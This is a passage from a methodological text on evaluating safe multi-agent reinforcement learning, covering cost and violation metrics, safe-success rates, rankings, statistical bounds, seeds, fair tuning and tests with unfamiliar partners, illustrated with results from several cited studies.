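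| Robot | Method | Return, 1 million steps | Cost, 1 million steps | Return, 10 million steps | Cost, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| Ant, 2 agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant, 4 agents | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| Ant, 4 agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
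| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |

As MACPO's robots learned to run, their costs rose, almost reaching the budget on two of the three tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian's robots also learned to run, but their costs stayed near zero. Early in training, the two methods' costs had been nearly identical. Early costs also failed to predict later ones for CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's own method. On the two-agent Ant task, its mean cost was zero after 100,000 steps, so a test that stopped there would have recorded perfect safety, but the cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps and ended at 17.4.

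One way to prevent inactivity from looking safe is to penalize it. If a battle in the StarCraft experiments ends with enemies alive, the casualty cost normally counts the surviving allied units as well as the lost ones. In an eight-against-eight battle, the agents that avoided combat because their cost weight was too high therefore ended with the maximum cost of 8.00. But the cost then no longer measures casualties, since a cost of 8 could mean that all eight units died or that all eight survived a battle they refused to fight. Reporting casualties and wins separately distinguishes these outcomes.

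### Agents that leave early or get replaced

In some environments, an agent is removed when it crashes, so it can't commit any further violations. Suppose each step in contact with an obstacle counts as one violation. One method's robots crash at step 10 of a 200-step episode and are removed, with 1 violation each. Another method's robots complete the episode but brush against a wall for three steps, with 3 violations each. The first method has fewer violations per episode but more per step of operation: 1/10 = 0.1, against 3/200 = 0.015 for the second. If the crashed robots instead stayed in contact with the obstacle until the end of the episode, the same crash would give each of them 191 violations.

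A simulator can keep exposure constant by replacing the agents that leave. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) tested a method for autonomous vehicles this way. One policy chooses a manoeuvre for each vehicle, and another carries it out within limits set by control barrier functions, which restrict the vehicle's actions so that it cannot leave a set of safe states. The simulator removes a vehicle when it reaches its destination, crashes or leaves the road, and immediately adds a new one. Before removal, the old vehicle stays in place for two seconds as an obstacle. Any vehicle that hits it also counts as a failure, so a single driving error can produce several failures.

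When a new vehicle replaces each one that finishes or crashes, the number of trips in a fixed period depends on the method. Suppose one in ten trips ends in a crash, always near the destination, and trips take 100 steps under one method and 200 under another. Over 1,000 steps, each vehicle slot has ten trips and an average of one crash under the fast method, but five trips and an average of half a crash under the slow one. The slow method halves the crash count even though each trip is equally dangerous. The risk per trip is what matters to a passenger, but someone who lives beside the road may care more about the number of crashes per day.

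Because this simulator removes crashed vehicles, every vehicle that reaches its destination has done so without crashing. The success rate therefore measures both safety and task completion. Ahmad and colleagues report success and safety rates of at least 95% for their method. To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know how the tester counts vehicles still on the road when the episode ends. If the tester leaves them out, a method can avoid failures by letting vehicles stand still.

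### Safety bought with unfinished tasks

Staying safe can keep agents from completing their task. Under the 2019 MAMPS shield, for example, two robots that each brake for the other are safe but may never reach their goals. The package-pushing experiments of Zheng and colleagues show how common unfinished tasks can be. The table gives the percentage of episodes with one obstacle that ended in each of the four possible outcomes, calculated from the rates for reaching the goal, avoiding contact and doing both. Of the four methods, only MAPPO ignores the constraint.

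| Method | Delivered without contact | Delivered with contact | Not delivered, no contact | Not delivered, with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8 | 66.9 | 1.6 | 22.7 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 39.7 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 6.6 | 46.4 | 11.4 |

SafeDiSTL avoided contact with the obstacle in 82% of episodes, but the package never arrived in more than half of those. Under MAPPO-Lagrangian, the package failed to arrive in about four-fifths of the episodes without contact. Agents that fail at the task are not necessarily safe either. Under MACPO, the package never arrived, yet it hit the obstacle in nine out of ten episodes.

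If failed deliveries must be retried, each failure also adds another episode in which contact can occur. To deliver 100 packages, MAPPO would need about 132 episodes, 118 of them with contact. MAPPO-Lagrangian would need about 295 episodes, with contact in 196, and SafeDiSTL about 237, with contact in 43. MAPPO-Lagrangian has contact in a smaller share of its episodes than MAPPO, but it has more episodes with contact per delivery because it needs more than twice as many attempts.

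In Zheng and colleagues' traffic task, all three constrained methods reduced overloading of the central zone to about the same level, so the violation measures barely separate them. But SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Holding cars back also moves some of the delay to the outer zones, where it doesn't count as a violation. Under SafeDiSTL, time spent in the centre fell to 8.8% of MAPPO's, but that figure excludes time spent waiting to enter, which also matters to drivers.

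### Minor and severe violations

A count also gives every violation the same weight. In the traffic task, the centre is overloaded when it holds more than about 8,786 vehicles. An episode that briefly exceeds this limit by one vehicle counts the same as an episode of gridlock. The peak violation and the time above the limit distinguish such episodes by the size and duration of the overload.

Some violations can also be undone, while others can't. Shmueli and Shperberg chose their two benchmarks partly for this contrast, because a robot that exceeds a speed limit can slow down again, but a team can't recover a lost unit. Adding the two kinds together would give a moment of speeding the same weight as a lost unit.

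A tester who doesn't want to choose a weight for each violation can count the violations that exceed each of several severity levels. Suppose one method causes ten overlaps of 1 cm with an obstacle and another causes a single overlap of 30 cm. Counting overlaps deeper than 0, 5 and 20 cm gives 10, 0 and 0 for the first method and 1, 1 and 1 for the second. Readers can then decide which level matters to them.

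### Counting only safe completions

The safe-success rate, defined earlier, gives no credit for inactivity or for reckless success. The table shows this rate as a percentage for all versions of the transport task, with standard deviations across six training runs.

| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
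| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 2.2 ± 1.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 ± 9.6 | 16.2 ± 11.0 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |

SafeDiSTL has the highest mean in all three versions, by a wide margin with one obstacle and a small one with three. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact in 21.2% of episodes and SafeDiSTL in 17.4%, so ranking by violations would reverse their order. Neither ranking is reliable, because the standard deviations overlap for both measures.

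The table also shows a weakness of the safe-success rate, which treats a package that stops safely short of the goal the same as one that crashes. Zheng and colleagues call MAPPO-Lagrangian the closest rival in all three versions, but with one obstacle MAPPO has a slightly higher safe-success rate (8.8% against 7.0%). Yet MAPPO's package hit the obstacle in about 90% of episodes, compared with about 67% for MAPPO-Lagrangian's. The four-outcome table avoids the problem and takes up hardly more space.

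Testers must also define task completion. In a navigation task, four agents must pass through two narrow gaps while staying close enough to communicate, and they succeed if all four are in the destination area for the last 20 steps. SafeDiSTL succeeded most often, in 71.9% of episodes, but MAPPO had the highest return, so the leading method depends on which measure is used. The traffic task has no natural point of completion, so Zheng and colleagues report completed trips and overload-free episodes instead of a safe-success rate.

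### Counting return only within the budget

When a task has a return but no clear end point, a tester can count a policy's return if the policy is feasible and disregard it otherwise. Patel and Truong's feasible return applies this rule to the best checkpoint during training. The table applies it to final policies after 1 million steps in the HalfCheetah task, with a strict budget of 5. Shmueli and Shperberg tried three ways of adjusting CA-MAMBA's penalty weight. Two change it in small or larger steps, and the third uses a controller that reacts to the current excess cost, its running total and its latest change.

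| Method | Return | Cost | Return that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 181 | 0.00 | 181 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 775 | 0.23 | 775 |
| CA-MAMBA, small steps | 1,973 | 18.17 | none |
| CA-MAMBA, larger steps | 1,481 | 4.56 | 1,481 |
| CA-MAMBA, controller | 2,271 | 5.22 | none |

This score handles inactivity well, since MACPO scores only 181 despite its zero cost. But the score drops abruptly once a method exceeds the budget. The controller version had the highest return and exceeded the budget by 0.22, which is small compared with the standard deviation of its cost across runs (2.87). Yet it gets the same score as the version with small steps, whose cost was more than three times the budget. A method already within the budget gains nothing from reducing its cost further. Both properties are reasonable if the budget is a legal limit, but less so if the designer picked a round number.

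### Plotting both measures

A plot with cost on one axis and return on the other needs no weights and has no abrupt cutoff. It is most informative when it includes several versions of each method, because changing the penalty weight can greatly change a method's cost and return. In the same HalfCheetah task, CA-MAMBA had a return of 2,550 and a cost of about 400 when it ignored cost. With a penalty weight learned for a budget of 25, the return was 2,527 and the cost 16.6. With the weight fixed at 1, they were 2,282 and 2.7. The returns vary widely between runs, but the means suggest that most of the cost can be removed with almost no loss of return, and that removing the rest reduces return more. If a paper plots one point for each method, readers can't tell whether a cautious method is better at avoiding violations or has a higher penalty weight.

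The scales of a plot can hide poor absolute performance. Zheng and colleagues plot safe success against return, expressed as a percentage of MAPPO's. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL keeps 98% of MAPPO's return, but MAPPO delivers the package in only 17.9% of episodes. MACPO keeps 46% of the return without ever delivering a package. The vertical axis covers a different range for each task, so a point near the top means a safe-success rate of 35.6% in one panel and 3.5% in another.

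### Ranking without weights

A cautious rule is to rank one method above another only if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. In Markov Stag-Hunt, the strong shield ranks above the weak shield because it led to fewer penalties and a higher return. Counting penalties alone would rank the unshielded agents first, but they also had the lowest return, so the rule ranks them neither above nor below the agents with either shield.

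Shmueli and Shperberg use a similar condition to compare learning speed. They count MAPPO-Lagrangian as having caught up with CA-MAMBA in a StarCraft battle only when its mean cost is no higher and its win rate no lower than CA-MAMBA's after 100,000 steps. Across the 23 combinations of battle and casualty limit in which CA-MAMBA won at all, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a median of 20 times as much experience to catch up, and in 5 of them it still hadn't caught up after 50 times as much. If they had required only an equal cost, a method could have caught up by avoiding combat in any battle where surviving units add no cost.

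The experiments also included a second StarCraft cost, which adds 1 at each step for every pair of moving allied units that are too close together. The table shows four of the ten battles. CA-MAMBA had 100,000 steps of experience and MACPO had 1 million.

| Battle | MACPO: cost, win rate | CA-MAMBA: cost, win rate | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight marines against eight | 0.70, 0% | 0.58, 71% | CA-MAMBA |
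| Two stalkers against a spine crawler | 0.00, 11% | 0.00, 95% | CA-MAMBA |
| Three stalkers against three zealots | 0.00, 0% | 0.02, 97% | Neither |
| Banelings and zerglings on both sides | 0.65, 88% | 0.15, 57% | Neither |

The rule ranks CA-MAMBA higher in four of the ten battles and leaves six undecided. The last row is a real trade-off, so it seems right to leave it undecided. In the third row, almost anyone would prefer the team that wins 97% of its battles with a cost of 0.02 to the team that never wins. The rule can't rank the winning team higher, because it never ranks a method with violations above one without any.

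Adding measures makes clear rankings rarer. If two methods are equally good and the measures are unrelated, the chance that one method comes out ahead on all m of them is

```
2 × (1/2)^m
```

If measures are independent and two methods are equally likely to do better on each, the chance that one method beats the other on every measure is 50% for two measures but only about 6% for five. Adding equality, the worst-off agent's return and the highest cost of any agent to the comparison is therefore likely to leave few methods ranked above others. Evaluators may prefer to choose two main measures in advance and report the rest as well.

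The rule can also rank methods wrongly if its two measures are separate rates for safety and completion. In the transport task with three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact more often than SafeDiSTL (21.2% against 17.4%) and delivered the package more often (17.1% against 13.1%). The rule would rank MAPPO-Lagrangian higher, but SafeDiSTL more often delivered the package without contact (3.5% of episodes against 2.2%). Few of MAPPO-Lagrangian's safe episodes were also successful. If users need both outcomes in the same episode, the safe-success rate has to be one of the measures.

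### When safety should come first

All these approaches weigh task performance against violations. One can object to this where a violation could be catastrophic. Ahmad and colleagues point out that failures in vehicles and other safety-critical systems can cost lives, and they require constraints to hold at every moment, not just on average. On this view, a tester should rank methods by violations first and use return only to break ties.

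If methods were ranked by violation count alone, an agent that never moves would usually win. In the battle between stalkers and zealots, MACPO would rank above CA-MAMBA for avoiding a cost of 0.02, even though MACPO never won. The formal problem that Ahmad and colleagues set doesn't have this flaw, because the goal is the best performance among policies that never violate a constraint. A fleet that drives without violations therefore beats one that stays parked. The flaw appears when no active method reaches zero violations, as often happens in experiments, and the tester ranks the methods by how close they came to zero.

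The tester can solve this by setting a minimum level of task success, excluding methods that fall below it, and ranking the rest by violations. With a minimum win rate of 50%, only CA-MAMBA qualifies in the battle with the zealots. In the battle with banelings, both methods qualify, and CA-MAMBA ranks first because it violates the constraints less. But if the minimum were 60%, only MACPO would qualify there. Because the minimum can decide the result, the tester should set it before seeing any scores, perhaps at the level that a simple hand-written controller achieves.

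A minimum success rate can also select a dangerous method. If the transport task with one obstacle required delivery in at least half of all episodes, only MAPPO would qualify, although its package hits the obstacle nine times out of ten. A safety-critical comparison therefore also needs a maximum for violations, and the tester should be able to conclude that no method is acceptable.

Staying parked is the right decision if no method can drive safely enough. That is a good argument against deploying any of the methods, but it doesn't help in choosing which one to develop further, since a parked fleet gives its owner nothing they wouldn't have without it. Standing still isn't always safe either. In the driving simulator, a stationary vehicle obstructs the traffic behind it, and a tester who counts only that vehicle's violations would miss the crashes it causes.

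## How many runs, and which controls, does a fair comparison need?

A policy that commits no violations in a test may still be unsafe, because the test may have been too short to catch one. Suppose a violation occurs in a share p of all episodes. The probability that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean episodes, a tester can find the largest p that remains plausible by setting this probability to 5%:

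```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p        = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

If a policy completes 100 episodes without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true violation rate is at most about 3%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The bound falls to 0.6% with 500 clean episodes and to 0.1% with about 3,000. The Def-MARL study tested each policy from 32 starting conditions. With no violations in 32 episodes, the bound is 8.9%, or about one episode in eleven.

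Comparing two low rates takes even more episodes. A tester needs about 2,300 episodes per method to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

### Agents in one episode are not separate samples

With five agents, 100 episodes produce 500 agent-episode pairs. It is tempting to put n = 500 into the formula and claim a bound of 0.6%. But agents in the same episode face the same obstacles and react to one another, and a collision between two of them makes both unsafe at once. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same episode, the pairs carry as much information about the safety rate as this many independent ones:

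```
effective number = K × n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Here K is the number of episodes and n is the number of agents. For 100 episodes and five agents, the effective sample size is 500 if r = 0, 167 if r = 0.5 and 100 if r = 1. Testers rarely know r, so it is safer to treat the episode as the unit. The 3% bound on the episode violation rate then also applies to the share of unsafe agent-episode pairs, because that share cannot exceed the episode violation rate.

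Testers can compare methods more precisely with the same number of episodes by starting every method from the same situations. Suppose two policies each run from the same 500 starts. Both commit violations in 50, only the first in 22, only the second in 8, and neither in 420. Their violation rates are 14.4% and 11.6%. Treating the two sets of episodes as unrelated gives the difference of 2.8 percentage points a standard error of 2.1 points. Comparing the policies start by start reduces the standard error to 1.1 points, because the 50 shared failures cancel. Zheng and colleagues used common starts in all their tasks: 500 for each version of the transport task, 128 for navigation and 1,000 for traffic.

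### More episodes do not replace more training runs

All these figures describe one trained policy, but a claim about a method also has to cover the other policies it might have produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and lists the reasons runs of the same method differ, including the network's random starting values, chance events in the environment, random exploration and small irregularities in graphics processors' calculations.

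If 10% of a method's training runs end with an unsafe policy, the chance that five runs all end safely is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Most five-seed studies would therefore miss the problem, however many test episodes they ran. The formula for clean episodes also applies to clean runs.

| Training runs, all safe | Chance of this if 10% of runs are unsafe | Upper bound on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
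| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 6 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |

The same limit applies to averages. With R training runs and K test episodes for each, the variance of the estimated violation rate is

```
(variance between runs) / R  +  (variance between episodes) / (R × K)
```

If the average rate is 20% and the rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, five runs with 100 test episodes each give a standard error of 4.8 points. Increasing the number of test episodes to 10,000 per run reduces the standard error only to 4.5 points. Ten runs with 100 episodes each reduce it to 3.4 points and use a fiftieth as many test episodes as five runs with 10,000 each.

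Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on their single-agent tasks to measure how quickly extra runs reduce uncertainty. Half the width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank slowly. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that results on a task vary little between runs.

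### What the error bars mean

Many papers print a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation s describes how far individual runs scatter, and it doesn't shrink as runs are added. The uncertainty of the mean does shrink. For R runs whose results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the mean is

```
mean ± t × s / √R
```

The factor t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five, 2.57 for six and 2.26 for ten. The table converts the published results of four studies into this interval.

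| Study | Runs per method | Printed error bar | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and Shperberg | 3, sometimes 2 | Standard deviation across runs | 2.5 × the printed figure for 3 runs |
| Chatterji and Acar | 5 | Standard deviation across runs and episodes or steps | Unknown |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 | Standard deviation across runs | 1.05 × the printed figure |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 95% confidence interval | The printed figure |

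Three runs can be enough when the difference is large. On the HalfCheetah robot, Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, had a return of 2,527 ± 229 after 1 million steps, compared with 791 ± 66 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The 95% confidence intervals, 2,527 ± 569 and 791 ± 164, are far apart. But three runs are often too few to show that a method stayed within its cost budget. On the two-agent Ant robot, CA-MAMBA's cost was 17.4 ± 15.1 with a budget of 25. The interval runs from zero to about 55, so the true mean could be more than twice the budget.

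Chatterji and Acar's error bars are harder to use because they combine differences between runs with differences between episodes. In Stag-Hunt, agents with the mixed-equilibrium shield had a return of 2.57 ± 0.48 over the last 50 episodes of five runs. If all the scatter lies between episodes, the mean is accurate to about ± 0.06. If it all lies between runs, the mean is accurate only to ± 0.60, a range that includes the unshielded agents' return of 1.99. Publishing one mean per run would show how much of the scatter lies between runs.

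When two methods score similarly, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference instead of checking whether the error bars overlap. In the transport task with three obstacles, Zheng and colleagues report safe-success rates of 3.5% ± 2.3 for SafeDiSTL and 2.2% ± 1.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The difference is 1.3 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to 3.7, so six runs are not enough to tell which is better. With one obstacle, the difference is 28.6 points, far larger than its uncertainty.

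Costs are often far from normally distributed, because most runs may have a cost near zero and a few a very high one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default. The tester draws a new sample from the observed runs, with replacement, calculates its mean, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. The paper suggests checking whether the results are regular enough for the t formula, because the bootstrap generally needs more data to give tight intervals. The bootstrap also fails when no run has a violation, because every new sample then has zero violations too and the interval runs from zero to zero. For five such runs, the table above gives a valid upper bound of 45% of runs.

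A paper that compares methods on many tasks is likely to find some differences by luck. With 24 independent comparisons between equally good methods and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false finding is 71%. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons corrects for this. Shmueli and Shperberg's 24 combinations of battle and casualty limit come from only 12 battles, so the results are not independent. Treating 23 wins out of 24 as independent coin flips would give a probability of about 1.5 in a million, but they counted battles instead. CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than MAPPO-Lagrangian at every limit in 11 of the 12 battles, which has a probability of 0.003 if the methods are equally good.

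### Recommended practice and recent practice

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five single-agent methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much published results depend on luck. The median score across games, which papers on this benchmark commonly reported, needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became small. Since few laboratories can do that many runs, they recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. They compute its confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task. These intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task, but too narrow with three.

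The interquartile mean suits returns, but it summarizes safety poorly because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. Suppose eight runs on one task have mean costs of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 40 and 60, with a budget of 5. The interquartile mean is 1, well within budget, but the ordinary mean is 13.25 and two of the eight policies far exceed the budget. For costs, testers should report the worst run and the ordinary mean, which is the quantity the budget limits.

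Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how many test episodes they used. Their protocol uses ten training runs, 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps and 95% confidence intervals. At the end, the tester runs the best joint policy from training for 320 new episodes.

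A tester who selects a policy for its safety needs new episodes to test it. Training for 2 million steps produces 200 checkpoints. If every checkpoint has a true violation rate of 10%, each has a 3.4% chance of completing 32 episodes without a violation, so about seven of the 200 will appear safe. In 320 new episodes, any of those seven would commit violations in about 32 episodes.

Of the four studies in the table, only Tomilin and colleagues use at least ten runs and 95% intervals, and they study single agents. The three multi-agent studies all use fewer than ten runs and report standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues come closest, with six runs and at least 128 test episodes for each policy. Four studies can't represent the field, but they show that careful recent work still falls short of recommendations that are four or five years old. The reason is probably computing time. Tomilin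 and colleagues could run 20 seeds because their simulator runs on a graphics processor and, at its best, takes 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed why researchers have to choose tasks before running their experiments. They reanalysed published data on 14 StarCraft battles, in which the algorithm QMIX outperformed another, VDN. On six of those battles, two from each level of difficulty, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. Researchers who selected the battles after seeing the results could report either conclusion.

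Adding more runs can't show whether a result depends on a choice that every run shares. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, studied language models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition and the run as the unit of analysis. They described the same strategic character in plain prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. Changing the format alone shifted one model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but another's by only 1. Thirty runs with a single format would have given a precise estimate for that format without showing that the format mattered. For trained agents, the equivalent test is to vary details such as the order of observations or the length of an episode.

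### Equal tuning

Every learning method has settings that researchers choose by trial, such as the size of its updates. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, an agent pushes a block to a goal past hazards. Reducing the limit on how far one update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1, raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81 and moved them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. A researcher who tuned only the new method in a comparison could therefore produce a lead this large even if that method were no better than the others.

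Gorsane and colleagues therefore recommend the same computing budget for tuning every method. In safety work, the tester also has to state the criterion for choosing settings. Choosing by return alone will favour settings that violate the constraint, so a better rule is to choose the highest return among settings that stay within the constraint limit.

The final runs should use new seeds. If a researcher tries seven equally good settings, the best of the seven will look about 1.35 standard errors better than average through luck alone. The LiRA building results described earlier may have this bias.

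### Equal experience

The ranking of two methods can depend on how long they train. Shmueli and Shperberg compared all methods after equal experience, but also trained the rival methods for longer. In StarCraft, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than MAPPO-Lagrangian on nearly all 24 combinations after 100,000 steps. When MAPPO-Lagrangian had ten times as much experience as CA-MAMBA, CA-MAMBA's cost was lower on only 14. With 50 times as much, MAPPO-Lagrangian had both a lower cost and a higher win rate on 18. On the speed-limit tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian's return after 10 million steps exceeded CA-MAMBA's after 1 million for one of the three robots. CA-MAMBA is the better choice when experience is hard to collect, as it is with real robots, but the results don't show that it finds better policies when experience is plentiful.

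A comparison can be fair without giving every method the same number of steps. Gorsane and colleagues allow ten times as many steps to methods that learn only from their current policy's experience as to methods that reuse old experience, partly because extra steps take little time in a fast simulator. The choice depends on whether steps or computing time are scarce, and a paper can report both. It also has to define a step, since 1 million joint steps with five agents contain 5 million individual actions. The total should include any trial runs inside a method, such as LiRA's.

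### Equal knowledge

Methods can have the same amount of training experience and still start with different information. Chatterji and Acar's shields contain a rule written by a person, such as "don't hunt hare", while the unshielded agents must learn everything from reward. A shielded agent's better result may therefore come from the rule rather than from the way the shield enforces it.

A baseline that receives the same rule as a penalty can separate these explanations. In the Stag-Hunt game described earlier, a penalty c for choosing Hare changes the payoffs that the agents learn from. Against a partner who picks each action half the time, Stag yields 2.0 and Hare 2.5 − c, so any penalty above 0.5 pushes agents towards Stag early in training. With a penalty above 3, Stag is better whatever the partner does. Agents trained with a penalty of 4 should therefore also learn to choose Stag.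 If their final return, scored on the original payoffs, matches that of the shielded agents, the rule explains that return. The shield may still be better at preventing violations during training.

Tomilin and colleagues include a baseline that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate. At the easiest level, this baseline and the version of PPO with an adjustable penalty weight both stayed within budget on 88% of tasks. At the hardest level, the baseline did so on 25% of tasks and the adjustable version on 100%. Testing only at the easiest level would have shown no safety advantage from adjusting the weight.

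SafeDiSTL and the methods it was compared with had the same number of simulated steps, but SafeDiSTL also used the simulator's equations of motion. The versions with equal cost shares, described earlier, control for this extra information. Another useful control is the same learner with its constraint switched off. Shmueli and Shperberg ran this control in StarCraft and concluded that much of CA-MAMBA's low cost after 100,000 steps comes from learning the battle faster, and that the penalty on casualties lowers the cost further.

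### Training and the finished policy

A comparison needs separate results for the training period and for the finished policy, because a method can be good in one and bad in the other. Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training with the kind of excess described earlier, which savings can't cancel. They average it over training and divide it by the budget d:

```
cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, cost − d) / d
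```

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by an average of 50%. On a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, all four constrained methods tested finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by an average of more than 100%.

Like Patel and Truong's peak cost, this figure comes from separate test episodes and leaves out the violations that exploration causes. Shmueli and Shperberg instead take their final scores from training episodes. Those scores include the agents' random exploration and may understate how well the finished policy behaves.

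### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together learn to respond to one another, and their success may depend on habits that other agents don't share. Suppose a tester trains ten pairs of cars in the narrow-bridge game. In five pairs, the car from the north learns to go and the car from the south learns to wait, while the other five pairs learn the reverse. When the cars play with their own partners, every pair performs perfectly, with no collisions and a social welfare of 6.

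Now the tester matches each northern car with the southern cars from the other nine runs, which gives 90 new pairs. The cars' habits are compatible in 40 of them. Both cars go and collide in 25, and both wait in the other 25. The collision rate rises from zero to 28%, and average welfare falls to about 3.8. More test episodes with the original partners would not have revealed this. The 90 pairs come from only ten runs, so they aren't 90 independent results.

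The Melting Pot suite of grid worlds has this kind of test built in. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, place the tested agents among background agents that were trained separately and that the tested agents did not meet in training. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, and their score is their own average return. The tests exposed weaknesses in standard learning methods that were not apparent from their training scores.

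Formal guarantees can also depend on partners. In the example from Adalat and colleagues where the only unsafe outcome is both agents choosing 1, the first agent can choose 1 because the second has committed to 0. A new partner that hasn't made this commitment may also choose 1. The outcome would then be unsafe even though the shield's calculation was correct, because that calculation assumed the partner would choose 0.

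A violation with an unfamiliar partner isn't always the tested agent's fault, since a reckless partner may cause collisions that no agent could avoid. The tester can put a simple, careful controller in the tested agent's place and measure how many violations remain. It also helps to include several types of partner, such as cautious, selfish and erratic ones, and report the results for each type separately, because an average depends on how many of each the tester included.

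### A protocol for one comparison

Suppose five delivery robots share a corridor. Each earns its own reward, and each robot involved in a collision receives a cost of 1. A tester wants to know whether a shield or a learned penalty weight is better, and writes the following plan before training anything.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Three corridor layouts |
| Methods | Shield, learned penalty weight, fixed penalty for breaking the shield's rule, learner that ignores collisions |
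| Tuning | Ten settings per method, on seeds that the final runs don't use |
| Experience | 10 million joint steps per run, including any trial runs |
| Final runs | Ten per method and layout, 120 in total |
| Training results | All collisions, including those from exploration |
| Finished policy | Last checkpoint, 500 common starts, shield on and then off |
| Unfamiliar partners | Three robots from one run with two from another |
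| Main measures | Episode violation rate and safe-success rate |
| Also reported | Each robot's return and cost, the worst run, one row of data per run |

In a hypothetical test on one layout, ten teams per method play 500 episodes each. With the shield on, nine of the shielded teams have no collisions and the tenth collides in 150 episodes. With the penalty weight, every team collides in 20. The violation rates are 3% and 4%. If the tester treats the 5,000 episodes for each method as independent, the one-point difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the shield appears safer. But almost all the variation is between runs. Calculated from the ten runs, the standard error of the shield's rate is 3 points, so the averages don't show which method is safer.

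The results for individual runs are more useful than either average. An operator who can test a team before using it would prefer the shield, because 500 episodes easily expose the bad team, and the collision rate of each of the other nine has an upper bound of 0.6%. With the shield, an operator who has to train once and deploy without a test risks getting a team like the bad one, which collides in 30% of its episodes. One bad run in ten is compatible with a true share of bad runs of up to 39%. Every team trained with the penalty weight collides in about 4% of its episodes.
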